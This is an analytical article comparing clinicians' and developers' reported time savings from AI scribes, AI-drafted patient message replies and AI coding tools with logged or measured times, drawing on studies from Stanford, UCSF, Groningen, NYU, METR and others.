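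Small savings also make it harder to explain why clinicians feel so much better with a scribe. Rebecca Mishuris, the senior author of the five-centre study, says in Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use* that the reductions are unlikely to fully explain the changes in burnout found in other studies. In Wisconsin, the ten participants interviewed after the trial described less mental effort and more attention to the patient. They also called work outside working hours "rare", although the trial's logs showed no significant fall in it once extreme values were excluded.

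As the AI scribe spread to 556 clinicians in Wisconsin, the number using remote human scribes fell from 250 to 35, and the health system's costs for that service fell by $4.4 million. This financial saving is separate from any change in clinicians' time. A doctor who switches from a human scribe to an AI one may save no time, and could lose some if the AI's drafts need more correction.

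## Comparing clinicians' reports with their own logs

Several health systems have surveyed clinicians about an AI scribe and also extracted EHR logs for roughly the same people. Most compared group averages, which helps show whether clinicians overestimate their time savings on average. The San Francisco study matched each physician's answer to their own log, so its data can show whether physicians who report saving more time actually save more.

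### The San Francisco study

The 310 physicians in *Subjective and Objective Impacts of Ambulatory AI Scribes* began using the scribe between December 2024 and February 2025. They made up 19% of the roughly 1,658 who were eligible, and they used it in an average of 59% of their weekly visits. The survey was due 90 days after they started, and 252 of them answered the question about documentation time:

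| Effect of the scribe on documentation time | Physicians | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly decreases it | 82 | 32.5% |
| Somewhat decreases it | 136 | 54.0% |
| No impact | 24 | 9.5% |
| Somewhat increases it | 9 | 3.6% |
| Significantly increases it | 1 | 0.4% |

So 86.5% reported a reduction, and average logged documentation time fell by 4.9 minutes per scheduled hour.

Adler-Milstein and colleagues compared physicians' answers with their logs using ordinal logistic regression, which estimates how the odds of a more favourable answer change with each minute of change in logged time. (Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't.) They adjusted for specialty and left out the 10 physicians who reported an increase, too few to model. The odds ratio was 0.975 for each extra minute of documentation (95% interval 0.94 to 1.01, P = .144). A ratio of 1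 would mean no relationship. As expected, physicians whose logged time rose were slightly less likely to report a large reduction, but chance could easily explain this result.

### How much the null result rules out

A ratio of 0.975 looks negligible partly because it describes a single minute. For a physician who saved 10 minutes per scheduled hour, compared with one who saved nothing, it becomes

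(1 ÷ 0.975)¹⁰ ≈ 1.29

with an interval from about 0.9 to 1.9. According to the model, a physician whose logged time did not change had a 31% chance of answering "significantly decreases". With a 10-minute saving, that chance would be about 37%, or anywhere from 29% to 46% across the interval. The study is therefore compatible with no relationship and also with a moderate one. Judging by the width of the interval, it had an 80% chance of detecting a relationship only if the odds ratio for 10 minutes was about 1.65 or more.

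Even if the physicians judged their own savings fairly well, the study might not have been able to show it. Documentation time changes for many reasons besides a scribe, such as sicker patients or a backlog of notes. Averaging over 12 weeks removes some of this noise but not all of it. The published interval implies that the logged changes had a standard deviation of about 7 minutes across physicians. Suppose that the true savings had a standard deviation of 3 minutes, and that the rest of the variation was unrelated to either the scribe or the answers. Then

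correlation of reports with logged savings = correlation of reports with true savings × (3 ÷ 7)

If clinicians' reports had a correlation of 0.5 with their true time savings, the reports' correlation with the logs would be 0.21. The San Francisco result corresponds to a correlation of about 0.10, with an interval from roughly −0.04 to 0.23. That interval includes 0.21, so the result does not rule out a correlation of 0.5 between reports and true savings.

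The formula also shows that the correlation depends on how much physicians' true savings differ. If every physician had saved between 4 and 6 minutes, the standard deviation of the true savings would be less than 1 minute, and nearly all the differences between logs would be noise. The correlation between reports and logs would then be close to zero even if every physician knew exactly how much time they had saved.

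The form of the answers also made the comparison harder. More than half of the 242 physicians in the analysis chose "somewhat decreases", so there is no way to rank them against each other from the survey. Some may also have considered 5 minutes a significant saving, while others would have required 15. The analysis left out everyone who reported an increase, which narrowed the range of answers further.

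But even if the relationship were moderate, this survey would be a poor way to choose which physicians should see more patients. At the most favourable end of the interval, 54% of physicians who saved 10 minutes would not say that the scribe significantly reduced their time, while 31% of those who saved no time would say it did.

Adler-Milstein and colleagues suggest that perceptions may be more accurate when savings are large. They cite a predicted 42.5% chance of answering "significantly decreases" after a 20-minute reduction, compared with 31.1% after no change. But the relationship in the model behind those figures was not significant, and the model assumes the same odds ratio for every minute, so it cannot show that accuracy improves as savings grow.

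The study also suggests that some physicians benefit by feeling relieved and others by saving time, and UCSF repeats this interpretation in its own summary. That would produce a weak correlation between physicians' reports and their logs. But the correlation would also be weak if the same physicians got both benefits and the log measured their time savings badly.

The study had no control group, so the scribe may not account for the whole 4.9-minute fall. After adoption, using the scribe in an extra 10% of visits was associated with 0.5 fewer minutes of documentation per scheduled hour, or about 2.9 fewer minutes at the average level of use. Something else may have saved the other 2 minutes, though the scribe's effect may not increase linearly with use. Another change that helped some physicians more than others would make their reports seem to match the logs less closely, while one that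 sped up every physician equally would not affect the match.

### After-hours work in Hawaii

At Hawaii Pacific Health, 79 clinicians completed a three-month pilot of Abridge's scribe, ending in February 2025. Harvey, Morita and colleagues (2026), in *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, asked them before and during the pilot how many hours a week they spent in the EHR outside clinic hours:

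| Reported hours a week | Clinicians before | Clinicians with scribe |
|---|---|---|
| 8 or more | 25 | 6 |
| 4 to 7 | 18 | 11 |
| 3 or less | 36 | 62 |

If clinicians in the three bands typically worked 9, 5.5 and 1.5 hours a week, their reported average fell from about 4.8 to 2.6 hours, a saving of more than two hours. Logged pajama time, Epic's measure of evening and weekend work, fell by only 3.6 minutes per scheduled day, from 27.5 to 23.9, or 18 minutes over a five-day week. The fall was not statistically significant (P = .19). The published interval for the change, from −5.8 to +1.2 minutes, is centred on −2.3 rather than −3.6, perhaps because some clinicians lacked data for one of the periods. Harvey and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the scribe reduced EHR time outside working hours.

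The gap between the two hours a week that clinicians reported saving and the 18 minutes in the logs suggests that they greatly exaggerated the saving. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the survey covered all 79 clinicians and the log analysis covered only the 45 who used the scribe for at least 60% of their notes. But that difference probably explains little of the gap. If those 45 saved an average of 18 minutes, the other 34, who used the scribe less, would have had to save an average of more than four hours a week for the overall average to reach two hours.

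The definition of "after hours" probably matters more. Clinicians who finish their notes over lunch, or at 5 p.m. after the last patient, may count that as after-hours work, but weekday pajama time starts at 5:30 p.m. The heavy users' total time in notes fell by 13.6 minutes a day, or 68 minutes over five days. Even if they considered all of that time after-hours, it would explain only about half of the reported saving. The rest would have to come from other EHR work, work the log missed or misjudgement.

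The reports also moved closer to the logs during the pilot. The reported average was about 2.1 times logged pajama time over a five-day week before the scribe, and about 1.3 times with it. This is consistent with clinicians exaggerating less once the work felt lighter. Both ratios are rough, because they depend on the hours assumed for each band and are affected by the mismatches between the survey and the logs.

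### Evidence from four other health systems

*Evaluation of an Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation Platform for Clinicians* (Stults, Deng and colleagues, 2025) found a similar result at Sutter Health in California. Among 57 clinicians surveyed before and after they got a scribe, the share who said they spent an hour or less a week on notes outside clinic hours rose from 14% to 54%. Among the 91 clinicians with log data, pajama time barely changed, from 38.2 to 39.8 minutes, although time in notes fell from 6.2 to 5.3 minutes per appointment.

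The survey covered only notes, while the log covered all EHR work, so clinicians may have written fewer notes in the evening and answered more messages instead. The one-hour cut-off can also make a small change look large, because a clinician who goes from 75 minutes to 60 moves into the better group. Sutter also reassigned the licences of clinicians who withdrew or rarely used the scribe, which probably made the surveyed group more favourable to it.

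Clinicians at Akron Children's Hospital in Ohio may have been right about how much time they saved. In *Effect of a generative artificial intelligence digital scribe* (Pelletier, Watson and colleagues, 2025), 51 clinicians reported that their time on notes outside work fell from 3.9 hours a week to 2.8. Logs for 84 clinicians showed no significant change in time outside scheduled hours, but total time in notes fell by about 1.5 hours a week, which is enough to include the reported saving of 1.1 hours.

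Pelletier and colleagues suggest that clinicians' definition of after-hours work differed from the one used in the log. Epic's measure excludes the 30 minutes after the last appointment and gaps between appointments, such as a lunch break when a clinician might catch up on notes. If clinicians had stopped working through lunch, they could correctly report less work outside clinic hours even though the log showed no change in after-hours work.

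However, the 1.5 hours may be too high. Clinicians reviewed and edited the drafts in Abridge's web portal before moving them into the EHR, so the EHR log may not have recorded much of that work. They generated about 22 notes a week with the scribe. If they spent 2 minutes on each in the portal, the true saving would be about 45 minutes a week, and their reports would be too high after all.

Atrium Health, in North Carolina and Georgia, also surveyed clinicians who did not have a scribe. *AI-Powered Clinical Documentation and Clinicians’ Electronic Health Record Experience* (Liu, Hetherington and colleagues, 2024) reports that 47% of the 85 scribe users gave answers that implied less EHR time at home than before, as did 15% of the 55 clinicians in the comparison group. If only users had been surveyed, improvements like those in the comparison group would have been attributed to the scribe.

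After subtracting the comparison group's result, a difference of 33 percentage points remains in the survey, but the logs from the same programme show a much smaller effect. *Does AI-Powered Clinical Documentation Enhance Clinician Efficiency?* (Liu, 2024) compared 112 users with 103 controls over 180 days and found no statistically significant difference in the main EHR or financial measures. These measures included after-hours work, according to *Ambient AI doesn't improve efficiency across the board, study finds* (Fox). Clinicians who transferred at least 60% of their AI drafts into the EHR had about 7% fewer documentation hours than controls, but they had chosen to use the scribe that much. The second survey went out after five weeks, so it could have caught early enthusiasm that faded over the six months of log data. Some of the comparison group had declined the scribe after an information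 meeting and may have differed from the users in other ways.

The reports and logs agreed best at the University of Pennsylvania. For *Clinician Experiences With Ambient Scribe Technology to Assist With Documentation Burden*, Duggan, Gervase and colleagues (2025) followed 46 clinicians through a seven-week pilot, including two weeks of training, and compared their logs with those from the previous nine months. After adjustment, time in notes fell by 1.6 minutes per appointment (15%), pajama time fell by 8.6 minutes per scheduled day (17%), and both changes were statistically significant.

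The survey scores changed more. On a 7-point scale, agreement that documentation prevented a better work-life balance fell from 6.5 to 2.8, and agreement that the clinician could document a conversation quickly and efficiently rose from 3.6 to 5.0. These scores do not convert into minutes, so they cannot show whether the clinicians overestimated how much time they saved.

Of the clinicians who gave figures in their comments, one estimated a saving of about two hours a week. The average logged saving comes to just under one hour at 36.5 visits a week, but that clinician may have saved more than average. Others were less impressed, and one called the scribe "far less time-saving than I had anticipated". Duggan and colleagues did not report whether each person's answers matched that person's log, and the pilot had no control group.

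### Why reports and logs differ

People misjudge their working time even without AI, as the Toronto physicians did. The scribe studies suggest several reasons reported savings might be larger than logged savings.

The best-supported explanation is that clinicians experience lower mental effort as saved time. At Sutter, clinicians' ratings of how rushed they felt while writing notes fell by half, from 13.2 to 6.4 on a 20-point scale, while logged time in notes fell by 15%. In the UCLA trial, users of one scribe reported a lower task load without a significant saving in time. Doctors can worry for hours about a note that takes only minutes to write. One Pennsylvania clinician wrote that the scribe might not save much time but removed the need to rely on memory, and a clinician at Akron described no longer worrying about forgetting details when an emergency operation interrupted the day.

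If this explanation is right, the clinicians whose task load fell most should overstate their time savings most. The Hawaii and Akron researchers matched each person's before and after survey answers and had logs for many of the same people, but their papers do not report this comparison. Such a pattern would still be hard to interpret, because people who like a scribe may rate it highly on every question.

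A small survey of surgeons at Vanderbilt University Medical Center also suggests that clinicians' reports may reflect something other than time saved. Luo, McKay and colleagues (2026) found in *Ambient AI Scribe Technology and Perceived Documentation Efficiency Among Surgeons* that 31 of 40 scribe users thought their documentation had become more efficient. Of the 7 who said they had spent little time on documentation before, 6 thought so, compared with 25 of the other 33. In the San Francisco logs, by contrast, most of the savings went to physicians who had been slow. Seven surgeons are too few to settle the question, and the survey's participants rated their earlier workload only after they had started using the scribe.

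Clinicians may also best remember the visits in which the scribe helped most. None of these studies tests this directly, but it could explain the high estimates from a wider survey at Vanderbilt. *Enterprise-wide simultaneous deployment of ambient scribe technology* (Wright, Nall and colleagues, 2025) reports that users estimated an average saving of 6 minutes per encounter. Sutter clinicians spent only 6.2 minutes per appointment on notes before they had a scribe. Vanderbilt's notes may take longer, and Wright and colleagues did not compare the estimates with logs. If a scribe saved 6 minutes on one visit in five and nothing on the rest, the average saving would be 1.2 minutes, but a clinician who mainly remembered the visits where it helped might still estimate 6 minutes.

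Survey results also depend on who answers. Only 209 of the 947 Vanderbilt users replied. If they were right about the 6 minutes and the other 738 saved nothing, the average across all users would be 1.3 minutes. Enthusiasts are also more likely to adopt a scribe. When Akron first offered licences, 13 of 14 volunteers took one up, compared with 34 of 51 clinicians the hospital picked at random. In Pennsylvania, participants rated the scribe's likely effect on their work an average of 6 out of 7 before trying it.

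Selection can make survey results more favorable than logged results when the two cover different people, as at Sutter and Akron, but it does not explain why reports and logs match poorly for the same people, as in San Francisco. Volunteers may also save more time than other clinicians would, which would inflate both measures.

Many clinicians want to keep their scribe, and some may answer surveys with that in mind. At Vanderbilt, 91% of respondents said they would be disappointed to lose it. At Akron, the reported fall in burnout led the hospital to buy an organisation-wide licence. For *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout*, Olson, Meeker and colleagues (2025) surveyed 263 clinicians in six health systems. Abridge, the scribe's vendor, sent out the questionnaires for five of those systems, and the answers were not anonymous. Clinicians reported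 saving the equivalent of 10.8 minutes of after-hours documentation per workday, which Olson and colleagues compare with about 5 minutes in an earlier study of a different scribe.

Some evidence also suggests that deliberate exaggeration is not the main cause. Atrium's survey was anonymous and still found a large difference between users and controls, although anonymous users might also exaggerate to keep the scribe. In Hawaii and at Sutter, reported burnout did not improve significantly. Clinicians trying to make the scribe look good would probably have reported less burnout too.

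Some of the reported savings may be real but missing from the logs. A clinician who stops jotting notes on paper saves time that the EHR never recorded. Clinicians may also count more tasks as documentation than researchers do. In *Evaluation of an AI Medical Scribe After 236,153 Notes Generated*, physicians reported spending much longer on documentation than the scribe's records of their editing showed, and the researchers think the physicians were including tasks such as prescriptions and referrals.

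### Why relief does not show more output

A hospital may reasonably decide that a scribe is worth paying for even if clinicians misjudge how much time it saves. Less exhausting work is a benefit in itself, and it may persuade some clinicians to stay. The share of survey respondents with burnout fell from 55% to 33% at Akron, and from 52% to 39% in the study by Olson and colleagues, though neither study had a control group. Vanderbilt bought its scribe mainly to reduce clinicians' burden and keep them from leaving. It did not ask them to see more patients, and recovered about 40% of the cost by cutting back on human scribes.

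But output rises only if clinicians use what they have gained to do more or better work, and feeling relieved does not show that they do. In Pennsylvania, clinicians' agreement that they could reasonably see more patients did not change significantly, going from 3.3 to 3.1 out of 7. At Akron, the share who thought they could add another patient to their day was 71% before the scribe and 67% afterwards. In the study by Olson and colleagues, clinicians became slightly more willing to add an urgent patient, but the number they thought they could add stayed at about 2.2. Clinicians have a reason to answer cautiously, since saying they could see more patients could bring them more work.

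Records of the work done also show little extra output. Haberle, Cleveland and colleagues (2024) found in *The impact of nuance DAX ambient listening AI documentation* that clinicians' engagement tended to improve, but their logged after-hours EHR time got significantly worse and their productivity did not improve significantly. At the five US academic centres, access to a scribe was associated with only about half an extra visit a week. Better notes and more attention to patients may be very valuable, but researchers would need to measure the quality of care to show that, rather than ask clinicians about time.

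A hospital can undo the benefit of AI if it mistakes doctors' relief for spare time and books more appointments. Suppose doctors who see 20 patients a day report in a survey that they save 6 minutes per patient. That would free two hours, enough for four more half-hour appointments. If the true saving is 1 minute per patient, only 20 minutes are free, and the four appointments would lengthen each doctor's day by 100 minutes.

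## Timing replies to patient messages drafted by AI

A draft-reply tool gives the clinician more to read with each message, so it can reduce writing time but increase the total time spent on the message. EHR logs can show this because they record when a clinician stops reading and starts to reply.

### Where reading ends and writing begins

In Epic, the clinician opens a message, sees the draft beside it, and clicks "start with draft" or "start blank reply". Researchers count the time from opening the message to that click as reading, and the time from the click to sending the reply as writing.

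Suppose a doctor spends 25 seconds reading a message and 70 seconds typing a reply. When AI drafts the reply, the doctor spends another 10 seconds reading the draft but only 55 seconds editing it. Reading time rises by 40% and writing time falls by 21%, but the whole reply takes 90 seconds instead of 95.

These times are the difference between two time stamps, so they include silent reading, which a 5-second inactivity rule would mostly leave out. They also include any phone call the doctor took in between, so researchers discard the longest times. *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages* (Garcia, Ma and colleagues, 2024), which reported the first large pilot, dropped anything over 50 minutes. A later Dutch study dropped reading times over 10 minutes and writing times over 6 minutes.

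Timing starts when the clinician *last* opened the message. If a doctor reads a message and its draft in the morning and comes back to answer after lunch, the morning's reading does not count. The click that separates reading from writing is also an imperfect boundary, so total time is more reliable than either part. Some people will click "start with draft" at once and read the draft in the editing window, where their reading is logged as writing. This may have happened with ten gastroenterology nurses in the pilot, whose reading time fell by 50 seconds while their writing time rose by 40.

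### The 2023 pilots at Stanford and San Diego

For five weeks in July and August 2023, Stanford gave primary care and gastroenterology staff draft replies written by OpenAI's GPT-4. Garcia and colleagues compared 162 clinicians' logs from this period with their logs from the five weeks from late May to early July. On average, the clinicians used 20% of the drafts available to them.

| Average | Before | With drafts | Change |
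|---|---|---|---|
| Reading time | 113.0 s | 118.3 s | +6.7 s |
| Writing time | 146.7 s | 149.5 s | +5.1 s |
| Whole reply | 259.7 s | 267.9 s | +11.8 s |
| Task load, scale 0–100 | 61.3 | 47.3 | about −14 |
| Agreement that the tool saves time (1 is strongest, 5 weakest) | 2.23 | 2.29 | not significant |

(The changes in time cover only clinicians who replied to messages in both periods, so they differ from the gaps between the columns.)

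None of the changes in time was statistically significant. The published spread implies a 95% interval for the average change in total time per reply of about 6 seconds saved to 29 seconds added, so a large average saving is unlikely unless the messages also became harder to answer. However, the average includes the quarter of replies for which the clinician had no draft.

The survey results come from 73 clinicians who answered both before and after the pilot. Their first answer about saving time was a forecast, and the average was almost the same after five weeks of experience. But individual answers became more spread out, so some clinicians had probably grown more convinced and others less. The seven clinical pharmacists surveyed were the most convinced, with an average of 1.43. In the logs, however, the pharmacists' replies took 54 seconds longer than before. With so few pharmacists,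 the increase could be due to chance, but the logs don't support their impression.

The drop in task load is also hard to attribute to the drafts. Gastroenterology physicians and advanced practice providers used an average of 1.1 drafts each over the five weeks. Among those surveyed, critics of the tool outnumbered promoters, yet task load fell by 16 points. The 21 who answered the surveys may have used more drafts than their colleagues, but a few drafts in five weeks would hardly make the work feel that much lighter. A quieter summer or enthusiasm for the project might explain the drop, but the pilot had no control group to test this.

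San Diego did have one. Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication*, randomly assigned 52 volunteer physicians to get drafts immediately or three weeks later, and also followed 70 colleagues who never got them. Across 10,679 replies, access to drafts had these effects:

| | Change | 95% interval |
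|---|---|---|
| Reading time | +21.8% | +5.2% to +41.0% |
| Writing time | −5.9% | −16.6% to +6.2% |
| Length of reply | +17.9% | +10.1% to +26.2% |

Physicians initially spent a median of about 26 seconds reading and 70 seconds writing. The changes therefore amount to roughly 6 more seconds of reading and 4 fewer of writing, which nearly cancel out. The trial was designed to detect a 20% cut in time, so it could easily have missed a small one.

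The raw reading times show why the waiting group was useful. Each cell gives the median, followed by the time that the quickest quarter of readings stayed within:

| Reading time | Before | Weeks 1–3 | Weeks 4–6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts from week 1 | 26 s (11 s) | 31 s (15 s) | 31 s (14 s) |
| Drafts from week 4 | 25 s (10 s) | 29 s (11 s) | 32 s (15 s) |
| No drafts | 21 s (9 s) | 22 s (9 s) | 23 s (9 s) |

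The waiting group's median rose by 4 seconds before it had any drafts, so the medians alone are weak evidence that drafts slow reading. The figures in brackets are more convincing because they stayed at 9 seconds for physicians without drafts and rose to about 15 in the other two groups only when the drafts arrived. It seems that messages physicians could once read at a glance now came with a draft to check.

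The drop in writing time, by contrast, could have led readers to overestimate the tool's benefit. The median fell from 70 to 60 seconds in the group that got drafts immediately, but it also fell from 71 to 64 seconds in the group that was still waiting for them.

### Later results from Groningen and New York

These pilots began within months of GPT-4's release, and the physicians had only weeks to get used to the drafts. Later deployments ran longer, and staff in some of them used the drafts more often, but the savings were still small.

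In *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues (2025) studied 919 replies by 100 physicians at a university hospital in Groningen, in the Netherlands, between March and June 2024. The physicians started with the draft in 58% of replies, but in more than half of those, the words they sent had less than a 10% match with the draft.

| Median | Blank reply | Draft, under 10% match | Draft, 10% match or more |
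|---|---|---|---|
| Replies | 390 | 302 | 227 |
| Reading time | 34 s | 54 s | 53 s |
| Writing time | 88 s | 100 s | 74 s |
| Total time | 157 s | 171 s | 153 s |
| Words sent | 34 | 37 | 54 |

(Medians of the parts do not add up to the median of the total.)

When physicians kept a fair amount of the draft, they spent 14 fewer seconds writing and 19 more seconds reading than when they started from a blank reply. The total time was 4 seconds shorter, a difference easily explained by chance (P = .69). Replies took longest when physicians started with the draft and then replaced it, which happened in about a third of all replies. Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues suggest that some of these physicians had clicked on the draft by mistake.

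As in most of the scribe studies, physicians decided case by case whether to use the tool. They may have started from a blank reply when a patient needed only a short answer, which would make blank replies look quick.

The same problem affects *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (Mandal et al., 2025), a larger study that analysed the logs of 75 healthcare professionals at NYU Langone Health in New York from October 2023 to August 2024. The staff used 19.4% of drafts, and use rose from 12% to 20% as the hospital improved the instructions it gave the model. Replies that started with a draft took a median of 331 seconds, compared with 355 for those written from scratch, according to NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings*. That is a saving of 24 seconds, or about 7%.

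But the system drafted an answer to every message, and 80% of them got no reply. A comparison of reply times leaves out the time staff spent looking at drafts for those unanswered messages. Stanford's researchers did time what clinicians did with messages besides answering them, and found no significant change (+1.3 seconds).

The most favourable figures come from *An AI-Powered Strategy for Managing Patient Messaging Load and Reducing Burnout* (2025), a study of 323 clinicians and support staff in 13 specialties. They used 38% of drafts, and using one was associated with a response time 13 seconds shorter. The reduction was 23 seconds for support staff and only 3 for clinicians, even though clinicians used the drafts more often (43%) than scheduling staff (33%).

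*A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 23 studies and found no strong evidence of time savings, although clinicians often perceived them. In one pilot it covers, staff used 12% of drafts, yet more than 90% of the nurses believed the tool improved efficiency. Clinicians in another pilot seem to have distinguished saving effort from saving time, since 72% of those surveyed thought the tool could reduce their mental load but only 41% thought it could reduce their time in the inbox.

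### Longer replies change the task

Hu and colleagues found that AI replies were longer than those written by people in every study that compared lengths. Some of the extra text remains after editing, so the patient gets a different reply than they would have otherwise. In Groningen, replies were 54 words long with AI, compared with 34 without it.

These data support two very different claims about speed. Dividing the median total time by the median number of words gives about 4.6 seconds per word for a blank reply and 2.8 for one that used the draft. By that measure, the tool makes physicians 1.6 times as fast. Measured per reply, they are only 1.03 times as fast (157/153), and this is the figure that determines how much sooner they can clear their inboxes.

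The choice between them depends on how much the physician would have written without AI. If that is 34 words, the extra 20 are additional output, and their value depends on how much they help the patient. Tai-Seale and colleagues suggest that patients may appreciate the added personal touches, but they did not ask patients. One clinician at Stanford said the tool drafted almost a whole letter in reply to a refill request that the clinician would normally have answered with one short sentence.

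People who report time savings may unknowingly be comparing against the time they would need to type the longer reply themselves. One San Diego physician liked getting more empathy into a reply "without me taking time to type it all out". Skipping that typing saves time only if the physician would otherwise have done it.

Some of the added length may also have required no work from anyone. In San Diego, replies based on a draft automatically included a statement that the physician had reviewed and edited the text. With a name filled in, the statement is about 90 characters long, while the 17.9% increase is only about 40 characters on a typical reply. If the character counts included this statement, it could explain a good part of the increase.

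### Counting edits instead of seconds

A hospital can compare an AI tool's drafts with replies that clinicians have already written, without deploying the tool. Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues did this at Dartmouth with several language models in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (2026). They trained another model to check, sentence by sentence, how much of a clinician's reply was already in the draft and how much of the draft the clinician would have to delete.

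The best commercial model Seegmiller and colleagues tested, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, produced drafts that contained 43% of the clinician's reply on average. But only 20% of the draft's content matched the reply, so the clinician would have to delete most of the draft. They combine the two figures into a single score, which they interpret as a 26% reduction in edits. When they used one clinician's reply as the draft for another clinician, the reduction was 24%. A low score may therefore reflect differences in how clinicians write more than the quality of the drafts.

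This study did not measure time or have clinicians edit drafts. The amount of editing is a poor guide to how long it takes, because deleting a paragraph takes a moment, while adding one sentence about a test result may mean looking up the result. Clinicians might also accept a draft that differs from what they would have written, as long as it answers the patient. In Dartmouth's press release, *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, the researchers warn that physicians may spend more time editing than they would have spent writing, but they leave measuring that time to future work. One of them, the family doctor Tim Burdick, guesses that drafts help substantially once physicians have to edit less than 30% of the content.

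Drafts from better models should need fewer edits. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses Generated by Epic* (Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues, 2026), six clinicians rated drafts for 51 messages without knowing which system had written them. On a four-point scale of expected editing effort, Epic's drafts averaged 2.38, while drafts from systems built on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 1.46 and 1.41. These ratings are again judgements about effort, and nobody timed the editing. The Stanford, San Diego and Groningen studies all timed replies using GPT-4 drafts, so they may understate the time a current model could save.

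### How a useful draft can lose time overall

Suppose a clinician uses 20% of drafts, and each one used saves 30 seconds of writing. Epic has claimed a saving of about that size for nurses at the Mayo Clinic, according to Becker's Hospital Review. Suppose also that every draft, used or not, takes 8 seconds to read. Then

net saving per message = (share of drafts used × writing time saved) − reading time per draft = (0.20 × 30) − 8 = −2 seconds

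The clinician loses 2 seconds per message. The clinician would break even if the share of drafts used equaled the reading time divided by the writing time saved, which is 8 ÷ 30, or 27%.

Over a day with 50 messages, the clinician saves 300 seconds on ten replies but spends 400 seconds reading drafts, a net loss of 100 seconds. The ten replies are easy to remember because each draft spared the clinician from typing a paragraph, while the reading is easy to overlook at 8 seconds per message. A clinician who remembers saving 30 seconds on a reply and applies that figure to all 50 messages will report saving 25 minutes a day.

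None of these studies asked clinicians about each message as they answered it, so whether memory works this way here is untested, but the comments from Stanford fit the idea. Garcia and colleagues counted 12 positive comments about the tool's effect on time and only one negative. However, one clinician complained of having to read the draft before starting on the patient's request, and the researchers filed that comment under workflow, where negative comments outnumbered positive ones by nine to seven. Another eight negative comments were about the drafts' length. Clinicians noticed the extra reading, but they may have thought of it as an annoyance rather than as lost time.

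By the New York figures, even a little time spent on unused drafts would cancel out the savings. Staff answered about 20 of every 100 messages. If they started 19.4% of those answers with a draft, they used about four drafts and, at 24 seconds each, saved roughly a minute and a half. The other 96 drafts went unused. If staff spent more than one second on each, on average, the tool took more time than it saved. They may well have skipped the draft when a message obviously needed no answer, such as a thank-you, but the published figures don't show whether they did.

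One remedy is to draft fewer replies. NYU Tandon suggests that future systems could draft replies only where a draft is likely to help. In the example with 50 messages, if the tool drafted only 25 replies, including the ten that the clinician would use, reading them would take 200 seconds instead of 400. The loss of 100 seconds would become a gain of 100, even though the drafts were no better.

An average taken only over the drafts that people used would be 30 seconds in both cases, so it would miss this change. Hospitals publish such averages. Memorial Hermann (2026), a health system in Houston, reports that a newer Epic tool for commenting on test results saves nine seconds per comment, counting only clinicians who started with the draft. To find the net saving, the health system would also have to count the time clinicians spent on drafts they rejected.

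## Timing software developers who work with AI

Programmers have no equivalent of the EHR log. Version-control software records each change to a program's code and when the developer saved it, but not how long the developer worked on it. The best-known study of whether AI makes programmers faster therefore relied on times the programmers entered themselves.

METR ran this trial between February and June 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) report in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* that tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI (interval +2% to +39%), yet the developers believed that AI had cut their time by 20%. The slowdown is now mainly of historical interest because the developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which much stronger models have replaced. But in May 2026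 METR knew of no other study that had compared developers' reports with experimental results for the same people and the same measure.

### How the trial worked

Each developer listed real tasks, such as bug fixes and new features, from a project they had contributed to for an average of five years. They split tasks longer than two hours into smaller ones, then forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI on that task. Because the tasks were listed before the coin flip, its result could not affect which tasks were included. Developers could use any tool or none when AI was allowed, and could still use search engines when it was not.

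After finishing a task, the developer submitted the code as a pull request (a proposed change that another developer usually reviews), made any corrections the reviewer asked for, and then entered the time spent before and after the review. So the "measured" time in this trial is also self-reported, but it is fairly easy to report because it covers a single task the developer has just finished and doesn't require imagining how long the task would have taken under other conditions.

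The developers usually recorded their screens too. Becker and colleagues labelled 143 hours of these recordings, 29% of all the hours worked, noting what the developer was doing at a resolution of about 10 seconds. Before analysing these activities, they dropped tasks where the developer had broken the rules, the recording had failed for more than 10% of the time, or the time the developer entered differed from the recording by more than 20%. That left 74 of 128 recordings.

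A 20% tolerance is loose for a trial whose main result is a 19% slowdown. But errors in the entered times would distort that result only if they differed between tasks with and without AI. If AI made the work feel lighter and developers therefore entered times that were too short for those tasks, the true slowdown would be larger. Other ways of measuring the time gave similar results.

The raw average time was 34% longer with AI. By chance, however, the tasks assigned to AI were slightly harder, judging by the developers' forecasts. Becker and colleagues corrected for this with a regression, which in simplified form is

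log(time) = baseline + effect of AI + slope × log(forecast time without AI) + leftover variation

This reduced the slowdown to 19%. For a task that takes 100 minutes without AI, the forecasts, the developers' later estimate and the result were:

| | Time with AI |
|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | 61 min |
| Forecast by machine learning experts | 62 min |
| Developers' forecast | 76 min |
| Developers' estimate after the trial | 80 min |
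| Measured | 119 min |

On average, the developers therefore overestimated the time AI saved them by 39 percentage points. Even if AI lengthened tasks by only 2%, the most favourable end of the interval, their average estimate would still be 22 points too high.

The developers recorded their own times but still misjudged the effect of AI. Each completed only about 15 tasks on average, all of them different, and never did the same task both with and without AI. To notice a 19% slowdown, they would have had to compare averages across tasks that ranged from minutes to hours. They did predict reasonably well which tasks would take longest, with correlations between forecast and actual times of 0.59 without AI and 0.64 with it.

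### Why AI slowed these developers down

Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible explanations and found evidence for five:

- The developers were too optimistic about AI, which may have led them to use it where it did not help.
- They already knew their projects well, and AI slowed them down more on the tasks they knew best.
- The projects were large and complex, averaging 1.1 million lines of code.
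- The AI lacked unwritten knowledge about how each project worked.
- Its output was unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions and spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up what it produced.

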